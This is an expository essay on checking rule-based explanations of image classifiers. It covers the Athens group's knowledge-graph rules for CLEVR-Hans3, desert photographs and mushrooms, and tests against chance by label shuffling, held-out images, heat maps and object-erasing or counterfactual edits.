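Of the eight additions in the correct rules, only grey separates images that the classifier labels differently. The other seven mostly exclude images that get the same label anyway. A user who reads the correct rules to look for biases would therefore find only one real clue among the eight additions, and could not tell from the rules which one it is.

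A general rule with exceptions is more informative than a correct rule when the correct rule's extra conditions mainly exclude images that also get the label. This was true in class 3, and would have been true in class 2 if the group had considered the definition as a rule. It was not true in class 1, where dropping grey would have hidden the most important fact about the classifier. The best rule for class 1 left out the superfluous condition and was still correct.

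The claim does not extend to rules that cover the whole class. Those had between about 730 and 1,260 exceptions each, far too many to look through, and none of them revealed the bias. A high degree identifies the more useful published rule in classes 1 and 3, but in class 2 the rule with the higher degree mixes two kinds of image and explains neither.

This also makes the choice between correct and general rules less important. For each of the three classes, we could start from the correct rule, remove each condition whose removal adds almost only images from the positive set, and stop when the next removal would add many exceptions. This would give a correct rule for class 1, a rule with 14 exceptions for class 2, and a rule with two exceptions for class 3. A program could do this, although the group did it only by hand and for one rule.

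Such a program would have to be careful about the order in which it removes conditions. Suppose that the large grey cubes in the dataset were exactly the large metal cubes. Removing either "grey" or "metal" from "a large grey metal cube" would then change nothing, but removing both would include large cubes of every colour. A user who tested the conditions one at a time, as the group did, would conclude that neither mattered.

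## Whether the rules hold beyond the images used to find them

All the scores so far come from the same images that the search used to find the rules. A specific rule may separate the classes in those images only by accident and fail on new ones. A general rule may hold for new images but be uninformative, because nearly every image satisfies it, whatever its label. The Athens group's experiment with photographs includes a clear case of the second problem and a possible case of the first.

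### Rules for two kinds of desert

Liartis and colleagues explained a ResNet50, a larger network of the same family as the one in the CLEVR-Hans3 experiment. It was trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and its first choice is wrong 44.82% of the time. The group picked the two classes that the network confused most often, "desert road" and "desert sand", and ran the network on all of Visual Genome. They kept the 273 photographs whose top predicted label was one of these two, 139 for "desert road" and 134 for "desert sand".

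The descriptions used 1,155 concept names, because the group added every broader WordNet term above each of the annotators' labels. These were the best rules, with the last column showing how far each improves on a rule with no conditions:

| Class | Best by | Conditions | Precision | Recall | Degree | Matches in the positive set | Precision divided by base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
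| Desert road | precision | field; natural object; giraffe; body part; woody plant | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 16 | 1.96 |
| Desert road | recall | organism | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 139 | 1.06 |
| Desert road | degree | animal | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 118 | 1.41 |
| Desert sand | precision | instrumentality; road; communication; sky; tree | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 16 | 2.04 |
| Desert sand | recall | physical entity | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 134 | 1.00 |
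| Desert sand | degree | instrumentality; road | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 76 | 1.87 |

"Instrumentality" is WordNet's term for man-made things that serve some purpose, such as vehicles, tools and furniture. The paper gives the last rule a degree of 0.56, but the rule's precision and recall imply about 0.54.

The rules seem to have the two labels swapped, linking animals to "desert road" and roads to "desert sand". The second most precise rule for "desert sand" requires a motor vehicle along a road. The researchers suspect that some of the Places365 training photographs were mislabeled, and heat maps supported the link between giraffes and "desert road".

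The rule "physical entity" is uninformative because its precision, 0.49, is the same as the base rate of "desert sand" (134 of 273 photographs). Allowing for rounding, the rule matches at least 271 of the 273. In WordNet, "physical entity" sits directly below the topmost noun, "entity", so the rule matches any photograph with a labelled object. The rule "organism" is only slightly better, matching about 257 photographs and excluding roughly 16 of the 134 outside its class.

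The hierarchy makes rules like these possible. Without broader terms, a giraffe and a lorry have no kind in common, and merging them leaves only "something". With WordNet, merging them can always produce a broader term that covers both, and the result looks like a finding. The rule will hold on new photographs, so testing it on new data would not expose it. To do that, we have to compare its precision with the base rate.

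A program can make this comparison automatically. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which looks for rules that predict whether company founders will succeed, keeps a rule only if its precision exceeds the base rate by a statistically significant margin and it matches between 1% and 50% of all cases. These limits would remove "physical entity" and "organism", but also "animal", which matches 60% of the photographs and is clearly informative. When a class contains half the images, a 50% upper limit excludes nearly every rule that covers most of the class.

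The choice of photographs also limits what these rules can mean. The group dropped every photograph that the network put in one of the other 363 classes. The 72% for "animal" is therefore the share of animal photographs labelled "desert road" among those with one of the two desert labels, not among all animal photographs. A photograph of a giraffe in a field that the network labels "pasture" would be an exception to the giraffe rule, but it is not in the explanation dataset. The group could have checked the rules on the dropped photographs too, because it had already run the network on them and Visual Genome has descriptions of them.

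### How rich descriptions separate images by accident

Suppose we have ten images, five of them in the class, and we describe each image by flipping a coin for every term in the vocabulary, so that the terms have nothing to do with the images. A given term still has a 1 in 1,024 chance of applying to all five images in the class and no others. With 1,155 terms, the chance that at least one does so is 68%. We would probably find an exact rule with a single condition, but it would do no better than chance on new images.

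Such accidents become rarer with more images and more common with longer rules. With 273 images, a single random term has practically no chance of matching a class exactly. But a rule can be correct while matching only some of the class, and it can combine several terms. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose five terms from 1,155, not counting relations between objects.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same danger for explanations of neural networks in general. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In standard analyses, regions of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the analyses tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that when several explanations fit the data equally well, the chance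 of finding a spurious one grows with the number and complexity of the explanations considered.

### The odds for the giraffe rule

The giraffe rule matches 16 photographs, all labelled "desert road". If someone had written the rule down before seeing any labels, and the labels had nothing to do with the descriptions, the probability of this result would be

$$\frac{\binom{139}{16}}{\binom{273}{16}} = \frac{139}{273}\cdot\frac{138}{272}\cdots\frac{124}{258} \approx 0.000013$$

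or about 1 in 77,000. The first fraction is the chance that the first match is in the positive set, the second is the chance that the next one is too, and so on. For the correct "desert sand" rule, which also has 16 matches, the figure is about 1 in 143,000.

These odds are less convincing than they look because nobody wrote the rules down in advance. KGrules-H starts from photographs in the positive set and merges their descriptions, so the merged query matches those photographs by construction. If two photographs of the same giraffe have almost identical descriptions, their merged query may match only those two. It would then have a precision of 1 whatever label the network had given them, as long as both got the same one.

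Only the matches that did not go into the merge can count as evidence. The group doesn't report how many photographs went into the giraffe rule, and the answer depends heavily on that number:

| Photographs merged to make the rule | Other matches | Chance that all the other matches are in the positive set |
|---|---|---|
| none (rule fixed in advance) | 16 | 1 in 77,000 |
| 2 | 14 | 1 in 20,000 |
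| 8 | 8 | 1 in 310 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 in 18 |
| 16 | 0 | certain |

Even these odds are too favourable, because the search produced 138 rules for "desert road" and the table shows the correct one with the highest recall, which will look better than a typical rule.

We can get around this problem for short rules. There are only 1,155 single-term rules, and we can list them all without looking at a label. If the labels were random, the chance that "animal" would do as well as it did would be below 1 in $10^{15}$. Multiplying this by 1,155 allows for every single-term rule the search could have returned, and the result is still negligible. "Instrumentality and road" also passes this check easily, although there are 666,435 pairs of terms. For five terms, we would have to multiply 1 in 77,000 by 17 trillion, which gives a number far above 1, so the check cannot rule out chance.

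This is an advantage of general rules. We can be much more confident that "animal" reflects a real pattern in the labels than that the giraffe rule does, even though "animal" has about 46 exceptions and the giraffe rule has none. Perfect precision on 16 photographs is also weak evidence of perfect precision elsewhere. Even if the rule had been fixed in advance, a true precision of 83% would give 16 correct matches out of 16 about one time in 20. The best correct rule for the handwritten digit 1 has only two matches, the fewest possible for a correct rule from a merge.

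A short rule can still be wrong. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers planted known behaviours in language models and tried to recover the triggers by extracting rules. Simple decision trees produced short rules but recovered none of the exact triggers.

### Shuffling the labels and searching again

The complex structure of the query space makes it hard to calculate the odds of a coincidence for longer rules. We can avoid the calculation by measuring how well the search does when there is nothing to find:

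1. Keep the 273 descriptions as they are, but shuffle the network's labels among them, so that a random 139 photographs become "desert road".
2. Run KGrules-H on this new positive set, with the same merging method and the same settings.
3. Pick the best rule exactly as before, and record its score. For correct rules, this could be the largest number of matches.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times.

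If $b$ out of $B$ shuffles give a score at least as high as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}$$

If 40 of 1,000 shuffles produce a correct rule with 16 or more matches, $p$ is 41/1,001, or about 0.04, and the giraffe rule is at least somewhat unusual. If 400 shuffles produce one, $p$ is about 0.4 and the giraffe rule is not unusual. The comparison is fair because each merge necessarily matches the photographs it was made from, in the shuffled data as well as the real data.

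The result of shuffling the labels is hard to predict. Shuffling would split any group of similar giraffe photographs between the two labels, so a rule made by merging the descriptions of some of them would probably match others with the wrong label. That makes large correct rules less likely. But if the descriptions are so detailed that a merged rule matches few photographs beyond those it was built from, the search would find large correct rules in shuffled data too.

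The method comes from research on subgroup discovery, the search for parts of a dataset in which some outcome is unusual. *Exceptional model mining* (Duivesteijn, 2013) compared real discoveries with the false ones found in null datasets. *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026) makes the same comparison for rules about patients' survival. In 1,000 runs on null datasets made from the records of patients after surgery, the score averaged 16.9, with a standard deviation of 2.77. About one null run in eight would reach a score of 20, so that score alone is weak evidence that a rule is real.

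*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) uses a related test to audit language models. It checks whether a model makes more errors on examples that fit a given description. The test uses 499,999 shuffles and applies each one to every description at once to preserve the overlaps between descriptions. No description passed the test on the public benchmarks.

### What a shuffling test leaves open

Shuffling all the labels tests the assumption that no attribute is related to them. A rule can therefore pass because one of its conditions matters, even if the others are accidental. The finance paper *The Logic of Factor Portfolios* (2026), which searches for rules that pick profitable stocks, states this limit for its own test. The test controls false discoveries only when no rule works at all.

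The giraffe rule matches 16 photographs, all of them among the roughly 164 that match "animal", since every giraffe is an animal. Of those 164, 118 are labelled "desert road". If we draw 16 at random from the 164, the chance that all of them have that label is about 1 in 260, compared with 1 in 77,000 for a draw from the whole dataset. Much of the rule's apparent success therefore comes from a pattern that "animal" already describes. To test what the giraffe, the field and the woody plant add, we should shuffle the labels only among the photographs with animals.

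Shuffled labels are also a weak baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing a trained network with one that has the same architecture but random weights. We could use an untrained ResNet50 to divide the photographs into two groups, then search for rules that describe the groups. Its labels would be meaningless but perhaps not random, because photographs of giraffes in dry grass have similar colours and might end up in the same group. If the search found equally good rules for the untrained network, we could not attribute the trained network's rules to anything it had learned.

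Finally, a rule can pass the test and still fail on new data. *The Logic of Factor Portfolios* reports 10,000 shuffles, with the full search repeated after each one. The best rules found in data from 1973 to 2004 were highly significant, but they performed much worse from 2005 to 2024. We can use shuffling to check whether a pattern exists in the data we have, but we need new photographs to check whether it also exists in images from another source.

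### The test on mushrooms

The Athens group did test rules on held-out cases, but using a table of data about mushrooms rather than images. The table has 8,124 rows and 22 features, such as cap shape, and each feature has two to nine possible values. Each pairing of a feature with a value became a concept, giving 123 concepts with no relations or hierarchy among them. The classifier was a small neural network that labelled every row correctly in all the experiments.

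Liartis and colleagues split the rows into four parts. They used two parts to train and test the classifier, the third to find the rules, and the fourth to measure the rules' fidelity. They varied the number of rows available for finding rules. For KGrules-H, they used only sets of correct rules.

| Examples | Method | Fidelity on held-out rows | Rules | Average conditions per rule | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
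| 100 | KGrules-H | 92.70% | 4 | 14 | 0.15 |
| 100 | KGrules | 97.56% | 11 | 5 | not measured |
| 100 | RuleMatrix | 94.53% | 3 | 2 | 3.65 |
| 100 | Skope-rules | 97.01% | 3 | 2 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 | KGrules-H | 100% | 9 | 14.2 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | KGrules | 99.58% | 14 | 6.57 | not measured |
| 1,000 | RuleMatrix | 99.90% | 6 | 1.33 | 11.1 |
| 1,000 | Skope-rules | 98.50% | 4 | 2.25 | 2.95 |
| 4,000 | KGrules-H | 100% | 10 | 14.2 | 34.30 |
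| 4,000 | KGrules | 99.72% | 16 | 5.81 | not measured |
| 4,000 | RuleMatrix | 100% | 7 | 1.43 | 43.00 |
| 4,000 | Skope-rules | 96.85% | 2 | 2 | 3.01 |

KGrules-H did worst with 100 examples and best, or joint best, with 1,000 and 4,000. Most of the improvement came between 200 examples (93.4% fidelity) and 600 (99.6%). The group didn't time KGrules, which uses another programming language.

The errors on the small samples were all misses. No held-out row satisfied a rule but had a different label from the one the rule predicted. The rules were too narrow, as we would expect from a method that keeps every condition its examples share. A rule with 14 conditions fixes most of a mushroom's 22 features, so a new mushroom that differs in just one of those 14, even an irrelevant one, does not satisfy it. KGrules, whose rules had about five conditions, missed far fewer rows on the same small samples.

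This result supports preferring correct rules and shows that long rules are not always accidents. But RuleMatrix matched the perfect fidelity of KGrules-H at 4,000 examples with rules a tenth as long, so most of the 14 conditions were unnecessary.

The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The group chose the examples at random but gives only one figure for each method and size, so we can't tell how much the figures would vary between samples. *CORTEX* (2025) compares six rule-extraction methods over several runs and reports statistically significant differences between them in the number and length of the rules on every dataset.

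### How much of this carries over to images

The mushroom test was easier than a test on photographs would be, for several reasons:

- There were far fewer terms for each example. With 4,000 rows, the descriptions had 0.03 terms per example. The desert photographs had 4.2, more than three times as many as even the sample of 100 mushrooms, and they had relations as well.
- The rows were much more alike. They describe hypothetical mushrooms from just 23 species, so a held-out row usually has close relatives among the examples.
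- The features were the classifier's own inputs, and the same features described every row. Annotators of photographs choose what to mention.
- The classifier made no mistakes, so rules that described the mushrooms correctly also described the classifier correctly. The test could not show whether rules predict a classifier's errors on new cases, and with the desert photographs those errors are the interesting part.

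Some less direct evidence comes from images. In the 2022 paper, Dervakos and colleagues used the true labels of CLEVR-Hans3, so they knew which rules the search should find. With 20 images, KGrules recovered the definition of one class. With 40 or more it recovered two and came within one attribute of the third, and with 600 or more it recovered all three. Choosing the images carefully reduced the number needed to 43. The group found it useful to include images from different classes with similar descriptions, since these rule out conditions that fit only by accident.

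There are only 273 desert photographs, compared with 600. The group did not choose them for such contrasts, and their vocabulary is about 60 times larger than CLEVR-Hans3's. Accidental conditions in the two correct rules would therefore not be surprising.

The same paper compares methods on a real CLEVR-Hans3 classifier. KGrules reached a fidelity of 85.07% with four rules, Skope-rules 77.18% with 20, and RuleMatrix 58.09% with 42. The explanation dataset had 100 hand-picked images, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers measured fidelity on these images or on others. The figures therefore show that rules about objects suit images better than rules about table columns, but they don't necessarily show that the object rules hold for new images.

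### Testing image rules on held-out images

Held-out tests are routine in recent work on other kinds of data. *DiSARM* (2026) describes a method that uses language models to pick surprising rules from a dataset. In early experiments, many of the top rules failed on held-out data, especially when the dataset was small, so the method now checks rules on a separate 10% of the data before ranking them. Another 20% is not used until the end.

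*UNMASK* (2026) is closer to the Athens work, since it looks for patterns that reveal false cues in text classifiers. It tests each pattern on one part of the data, corrects for the number of patterns and classes, and retests those that pass on another part. *SubROC* (2025), which finds groups of cases on which a classifier performs unusually well or badly, also searches one part of the data and tests on the other. It compares each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance.

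A similar split of the desert photographs would leave few matches for testing specific rules. If we found the giraffe rule in one half, we would expect about eight matches in the other. Even if all eight were labelled "desert road", a true precision of only 69% would still be plausible. "Animal" would have about 82 matches there, enough to estimate its precision to within about ten percentage points. Correct rules with low recall are therefore the hardest to check, although their appeal depends entirely on having no exceptions. Shuffling uses all the photographs, so it suits small datasets better, but it can't estimate a rule's precision on new photographs.

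Held-out photographs also share any flaw that runs through the whole dataset. The odd rule about ears, plants, noses and wild animals could have passed a held-out test if the annotators had labelled body parts just as inconsistently in those photographs. We would need new descriptions as well as new photographs to find such a flaw.

Even a rule that holds for new photographs may no longer apply if the network is retrained. *CFIRE* tests its method on 50 well-performing models for each task to check that it explains equally good models equally well. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) sets a stricter standard for individual findings about classifiers of skin images. An effect of pigmentation counts as stable only if it appears in at least 12 of 15 retrained classifiers, and as transferable only if it appears in at least five of six classifiers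 trained on a different dataset. The audit also compares effects with those in 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels. The Athens group could apply the same standard by training several networks on CLEVR-Hans3 and counting how often the grey cube appears in the rules.

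## Whether the classifier responds to the attributes named in a rule

A rule can hold for thousands of new images and still name an attribute that has no effect on the classifier's output. If dry grass surrounds nearly every giraffe in the photographs used to find the rule, it probably surrounds nearly every giraffe in the held-out photographs too. The rule "a giraffe" would then pass a held-out test even if the classifier responded only to the grass. A rule can name the wrong attribute because that attribute nearly always appears with the real cue, or because the descriptions of the images are wrong or incomplete.

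### Attributes that occur together

In the cough example, Liartis and colleagues imagine that every patient with a sore throat also has a short recording. The rule "a sore throat and a lung finding" matches exactly the three patients in the class "seek medical advice". If the one patient without a sore throat has a long recording, "a short recording and a lung finding" matches the same three, so any score based on matches is the same for both rules.

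KGrules-H keeps everything that the merged descriptions share, so it would put the sore throat and the short recording in one rule, and the reader would at least see both candidates. A search for the shortest rule would pick one of them arbitrarily. The classifier is more likely to be responding to the recording's length, because length is a property of the sound file, while a sore throat can affect the output only by changing the cough.

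Rafael Penaloza raised this problem in his 2022 review of the first version of the group's paper, *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of queries*. He pointed out that the classifier might rely on the length of the recording, or on how often or how strongly the patient coughs. The group would then be "explaining through irrelevant labels" and misleading users. He considered this especially serious for black boxes, because nobody can look up the real reason for a classification.

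Liartis and colleagues conceded this in the published version, but replied that the rules can still point to possible biases, in terms the user has chosen. This is a fair defence of the rules as leads for further investigation, but the objection remains, because a doctor who chooses clinical terms will get clinical rules whether or not the classifier responds to anything clinical.

### Wrong and missing facts

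Errors in the descriptions affect precise rules and general rules differently. Suppose each fact is missing from the descriptions with probability $p$, independently of the others. A rule that needs $n$ facts then keeps, on average, this share of its matches:

$$(1 - p)^n$$

| Facts the rule needs | 1% missing | 5% missing | 10% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% |
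| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 14 | 87% | 49% | 23% |

At an omission rate of 5% per fact, a rule with three facts loses about one match in seven, while a rule with 14, the typical length in the mushroom experiment, loses half. Omissions therefore most affect long rules, which are usually precise but already have low recall.

Real omissions are unlikely to be independent. An annotator who overlooks a cube also fails to record its size and colour. "A large grey cube and a large cylinder" needs five facts about two objects, so at a 5% miss rate it keeps 77% of its matches if annotators miss single facts, but 90% if they miss whole objects. A rule also loses fewer matches when several objects in a photograph can satisfy it. If an annotator independently has a 5% chance of missing each of three trees, the chance that the description includes no tree is 1 in 8,000. A broad term such as "animal" benefits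 most, since any recorded animal satisfies it.

False facts are rarer in most hand-made descriptions, but a single one can make a correct rule incorrect. In CLEVR-Hans3, the rule "a large grey cube and a large cylinder" matches 93 images, all in class 1. Another 632 images contain a large cylinder and a large cube of a different colour, and the classifier puts them in other classes. If the descriptions wrongly recorded 1% of those cubes as grey, the rule would gain about six exceptions. Its precision would fall only to about 0.94, but its chance of staying correct would be $0.99^{632}$, or about 1 in 570.

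A search that accepts only correct rules would therefore probably discard the rule that reveals the bias. It might return a longer rule, with extra conditions that happen to exclude the six badly described images. A search that allows exceptions could keep the original rule, and anyone who looked at the six exceptions would see that the cubes aren't grey. This is an argument for tolerating a few exceptions even if we care only about what the classifier does.

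Rules that cover a whole class have the opposite weakness. All 125 images in class 1 contain a large cube, so "large cube" remains in the rule after every merge. If each description had a 5% chance of omitting it, the chance that all 125 included it would be about 1 in 600. The last rule on the list would then usually lack the one condition that every image in the class meets.

### Agreement with heat maps

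A rule's scores can't reveal either kind of error, so we need other evidence about the classifier. For the desert photographs, Liartis and colleagues compared their rules with heat maps from Score-CAM, which masks parts of an image to estimate how much each matters to the prediction. Unlike the search for rules, Score-CAM requires access to the network's inner layers.

They published maps for six photographs, three from each class. The maps supported the rules. The network responded to animals, especially giraffes, in photographs it labelled "desert road", and to roads and vehicles in those it labelled "desert sand". In a seventh photograph, also labelled "desert road", the giraffe mattered less, and the network seemed to respond mostly to the ground, which was covered in dry grass.

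The network also often confused "desert sand" with "desert vegetation", so the researchers suspect that some training photographs of desert vegetation were labelled "desert road". If they are right, the network may have learned to respond to dry vegetation, and the giraffes may appear in the rule largely because they stand among it. The field and woody plant in the correct rule for "desert road" fit this explanation. But six maps support the animals and roads, and only one favours the grass, so neither explanation is secure.

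Seven maps are few for 273 photographs, and even a full set would show only which parts of each photograph the network responded to, not which attributes. *FiRe* (2026) similarly distinguishes heat maps, which identify regions associated with a prediction, from altered images, which can show what would have to change for the classifier to choose another class.

Heat maps are still a sensible first check. Liartis and colleagues suggest reading a few rules to find suspicious associations, then examining those associations with heat maps, so the user doesn't have to look through hundreds of maps for a pattern.

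### Why deleting a condition is not an intervention

When the group deleted "grey" from the correct rule for class 1 in CLEVR-Hans3, hundreds of exceptions appeared. Deleting a condition only changes which of the existing images we count. The classifier received no new images, so this does not test whether repainting the cube would change the label.

The large cubes in the class 1 test images have random colours, so the added images, which have cubes of other colours, shouldn't differ systematically in anything else. That makes the comparison nearly as good as an experiment. Chance differences between the scenes can't plausibly explain the wide gap between grey cubes and the rest, so we can conclude that the colour affected the label.

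Giraffes do not appear in photographs at random, so if we deleted "giraffe" from the rule for "desert road", the added photographs would probably also differ in vegetation, light and camera distance. Any of these differences could account for a change in precision.

Another possibility is to alter the description. *Explaining ELH Concept Descriptions through Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) defines a counterfactual in this way for descriptions written in ELH, a description logic. Suppose a knowledge base $\mathcal{K}$ implies that $x$ belongs to the concept $C$. A changed knowledge base $\mathcal{K}'$ is a candidate if it no longer does:

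$$\mathcal{K} \models C(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{K}' \not\models C(x)$$

The definition also covers the reverse case, in which the change makes $x$ a member. A counterfactual is a candidate with as few changes as possible. This works when the recorded facts determine which items belong to the concept. An image classifier doesn't take those facts as input. If we change "grey" to "red" in the description, the image may stop matching a rule, but the pixels and the label stay the same.

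### Removing objects from the image

An intervention changes the image and runs the classifier again. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, call for causal explanations, which identify the conditions that determine a decision. They cite discrimination lawsuits as a case where correlation is not enough. They also distinguish black boxes that we can query at will from those for which we have only a sample of past decisions. We can search for Athens rules in both cases, but we can intervene only if the classifier accepts new images.

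OCCAM, the system by Russo and colleagues that erases objects one at a time, needs only this kind of access. For each image it works as follows:

1. Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images, proposes concepts that might matter to the prediction. It can use any words, so nobody has to fix a vocabulary in advance.
2. SAM3, a program that outlines whatever a text prompt names, marks the region that belongs to each concept. OCCAM drops any concept for which SAM3 finds no region.
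3. LaMa, an image-editing network, erases one region and fills the gap with plausible background.
4. The classifier labels the edited image, and OCCAM records how far its confidence in the original label has fallen.
5. Steps 3 and 4 are repeated for each of the other concepts, always starting from the original image.

With $f_{\hat{y}}$ for the classifier's confidence in its original label, $x$ for the image and $\tilde{x}_k$ for the image without concept $k$, the score is

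$$s_{x,k} = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x}_k)$$

If erasing a giraffe lowered the confidence in "desert road" from 0.7 to 0.2, the giraffe would score 0.5. If the confidence stayed at 0.7, the giraffe would score 0, and we would have reason to doubt a rule that names it.

OCCAM stores the results in a knowledge graph that links each class to its images and each image to its concepts. The graph also links each image-concept pair to its score, outline and edited image. A user can query the graph for the concepts with the largest average effect on a class, and a language model turns the answer into a short report. The classes and concepts play a similar role to the classes and terms in the Athens rules, but the links between them come from edited images.

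Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, an earlier method that relies on a network's internals. They used 15,380 images from Broden, a collection with labelled objects, parts and materials. In each image, they erased the regions each method picked out. The table gives the average fall in confidence over all the concepts in an image and the fall for the most important concept, both as a percentage of the original confidence.

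| Classifier | Average fall, CE-FAM | Average fall, OCCAM | Largest fall, CE-FAM | Largest fall, OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 44% | 47% | 84% | 94% |
| ResNet18 | 49% | 52% | 88% | 96% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% | 50% | 87% | 96% |

OCCAM also found usable regions in 99.6% of the images, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM. OCCAM's advantage in the average fall in confidence is small, but in the largest falls, erasing a single concept usually removes nearly all of the confidence. The falls are relative, so one from 2% to 0.1% counts as much as one from 80% to 4%.

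The most important concept may also be the main object. In the published example for a class of parrot, the concepts with large effects include "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird" and "macaw", while "beak" and "eye" have very small effects. Erasing the whole parrot removes most of what there is to recognise, but erasing only its beak leaves the rest of the bird, so we can't conclude that the network ignores beaks.

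The classifier may also be reacting to the editing rather than to the missing object. Russo and colleagues checked this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ when processed by a standard network, with 0 meaning no difference. The distances were 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on ImageNet-S, another set of labelled photographs, and they conclude that the falls in confidence are genuine effects. That conclusion is too strong, because two collections can be similar overall while individual edits leave visible smears. The main experiments did not include a more direct check, which would be to erase a random patch of the same size from each image. If that lowered the confidence almost as much, the missing object would explain little of the fall.

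Russo and colleagues also ranked the concepts for five classifiers that match images with text, then erased the top three one after another. SigLIP's accuracy fell from 78% to 29%, then to 17% and 14%. For one version of CLIP, it fell from 69% to 23%, 11% and 7%. The ranking adjusted for the size of each region, so these drops are harder to attribute to erasing large parts of the picture. It also produced some odd cues, such as youth, which was among SigLIP's most influential concepts for "volleyball".

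Four language models and 30 people rated the reports for five classes, scoring how well they were grounded in a set of images on a scale from 1 to 5. Reports based on the graph averaged 4.78, while those based on plain summaries of the same results averaged 4.31. These ratings measure only how convincing the reports were when read beside the images, so a highly rated report could still be wrong about the classifier.

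### What a missing effect means

Erasing one object at a time can miss a cue when another cue is enough for the label. Suppose the network labels a photograph "desert road" if it shows a giraffe or dry grass, and a photograph shows both. Erasing the giraffe changes nothing because the grass remains, and replacing the grass changes nothing because the giraffe remains. Each would score close to 0, although the network responds to both. We would have to make both edits at once to see the effect:

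| Label after erasing the giraffe | Label after replacing the grass | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| changes | stays | the network needs the giraffe |
| stays | changes | the network needs the grass, and the rule names the wrong attribute |
| changes | changes | the network needs both |
| stays | stays | either one is enough, or neither matters |

Erasing an object tests whether it is necessary for the label, but a correct rule states a sufficient condition. To test sufficiency, we should add the attributes to images that lack them. For the rule about grey cubes, we could take the 632 images with a large cylinder and a large cube of another colour, paint each cube grey, and count how many images move to class 1.

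### Changing a single attribute

OCCAM would be little help in testing whether the grey cube's colour matters to the classifier. Erasing the cube removes its shape, size and colour together, so a fall in confidence would not show that grey mattered. To test that, we would have to change only the colour.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes edits of this kind for vision–language models, which give written answers to questions about images. In one example, a model dates a street photograph to the 1950s and gives the cars as its main reason. An editing program then replaces them with rounded cars from the late 1990s, and the model answers again. In another, the model calls a cat a domestic shorthair, citing its coat, and the edit gives the cat Siamese markings. If the answer doesn't change, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

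The same procedure would suit image rules, because each condition already names the thing to edit. For each match in the positive set, we could change one attribute and record whether the label changes. With $n$ such matches, of which $m$ get a new label after the edit:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{m}{n}$$

We should compare this with the flip rate for an attribute that the rule doesn't name. If repainting the large cube changed 90 of 93 labels and repainting some other object changed two, we could be confident that the cube's colour mattered. A program could re-render each computer-generated scene with a single colour changed, so the edit would be exact. It is harder to change one thing at a time in photographs. Giving a cat Siamese markings changes its face, ears, tail and body, and swapping in new cars may also change the reflections or make the image sharper.

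Most research on altered images searches for a change that produces a different label, without deciding beforehand what to change. According to Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, such searches reveal the transformations to which a model responds most strongly. They can therefore find cues that no rule mentions, but someone still has to compare the original and altered images and describe the difference. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) makes this easier by using a second network, which predicts named concepts, to guide the image generator. The user can then read the change as a change in those concepts, if the second network recognises them correctly.

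### Searching for cues in words

Changing a rule's conditions can test only the cues that someone has recorded. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for cues without descriptions or existing images. It generates images from text and revises the text based on the classifier's output probabilities.

The search for a class begins with the prompt "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws it, and the classifier returns its probability for the class. The system compares this probability with a moving average of earlier ones, to see whether the prompt is improving, and with a target. It turns both comparisons into short instructions, such as to continue with small adjustments or to try a very different subject. One language model uses these instructions to suggest a change, and another rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words. The search stops when the classifier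 assigns the label to ten pictures in a row, or after 1,000 attempts.

High-scoring prompts usually contain words that contribute nothing to the score. The system therefore draws a separate picture for each meaningful word, runs the classifier on each picture, and keeps the five words whose pictures get the highest probabilities.

Carnemolla and colleagues tried this on 30 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They compared the five words with the class name, using a measure on which random words score 0.03. The words scored 0.64 for a ResNet50 and 0.49 for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. CLIPDissect, which requires the network's weights and a set of images, scored 0.77 for the ResNet50 and 0.27 for the transformer. The researchers recognise that a low score is hard to interpret, because the search may have failed or the classifier may respond to something other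 than the object in the class name.

Several results suggest that the classifier sometimes responds to the attributes named in a rule. Water, waves and marine animals often triggered the ResNet50's "snorkel" class when no snorkel was present. The transformer's "space bar" class responded to scenes of typing even when no space bar was visible, and its "library" class often responded to classrooms. If the annotators had listed only equipment, we could not have found a rule linking water to the "snorkel" class.

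Carnemolla and colleagues also tested the words on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto matching or mismatched backgrounds. The search identified "water" as a cue for waterbirds and "branch" as a cue for landbirds. They used such words to find training images that went against the pattern, and retrained the classifier to do better on them. Its accuracy on the group of images it classified worst was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the true groups were known. The retraining required the original training images, but the improvement is good evidence that the words had identified a cue that mattered to the classifier.

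A generated picture is weaker evidence about a single attribute than an edited picture. The prompt "water" may also produce a beach, a swimmer and a blue sky, and any of them could raise the probability of "snorkel". The result then doesn't separate the classifier's response to water from its response to whatever else the generator tends to add.

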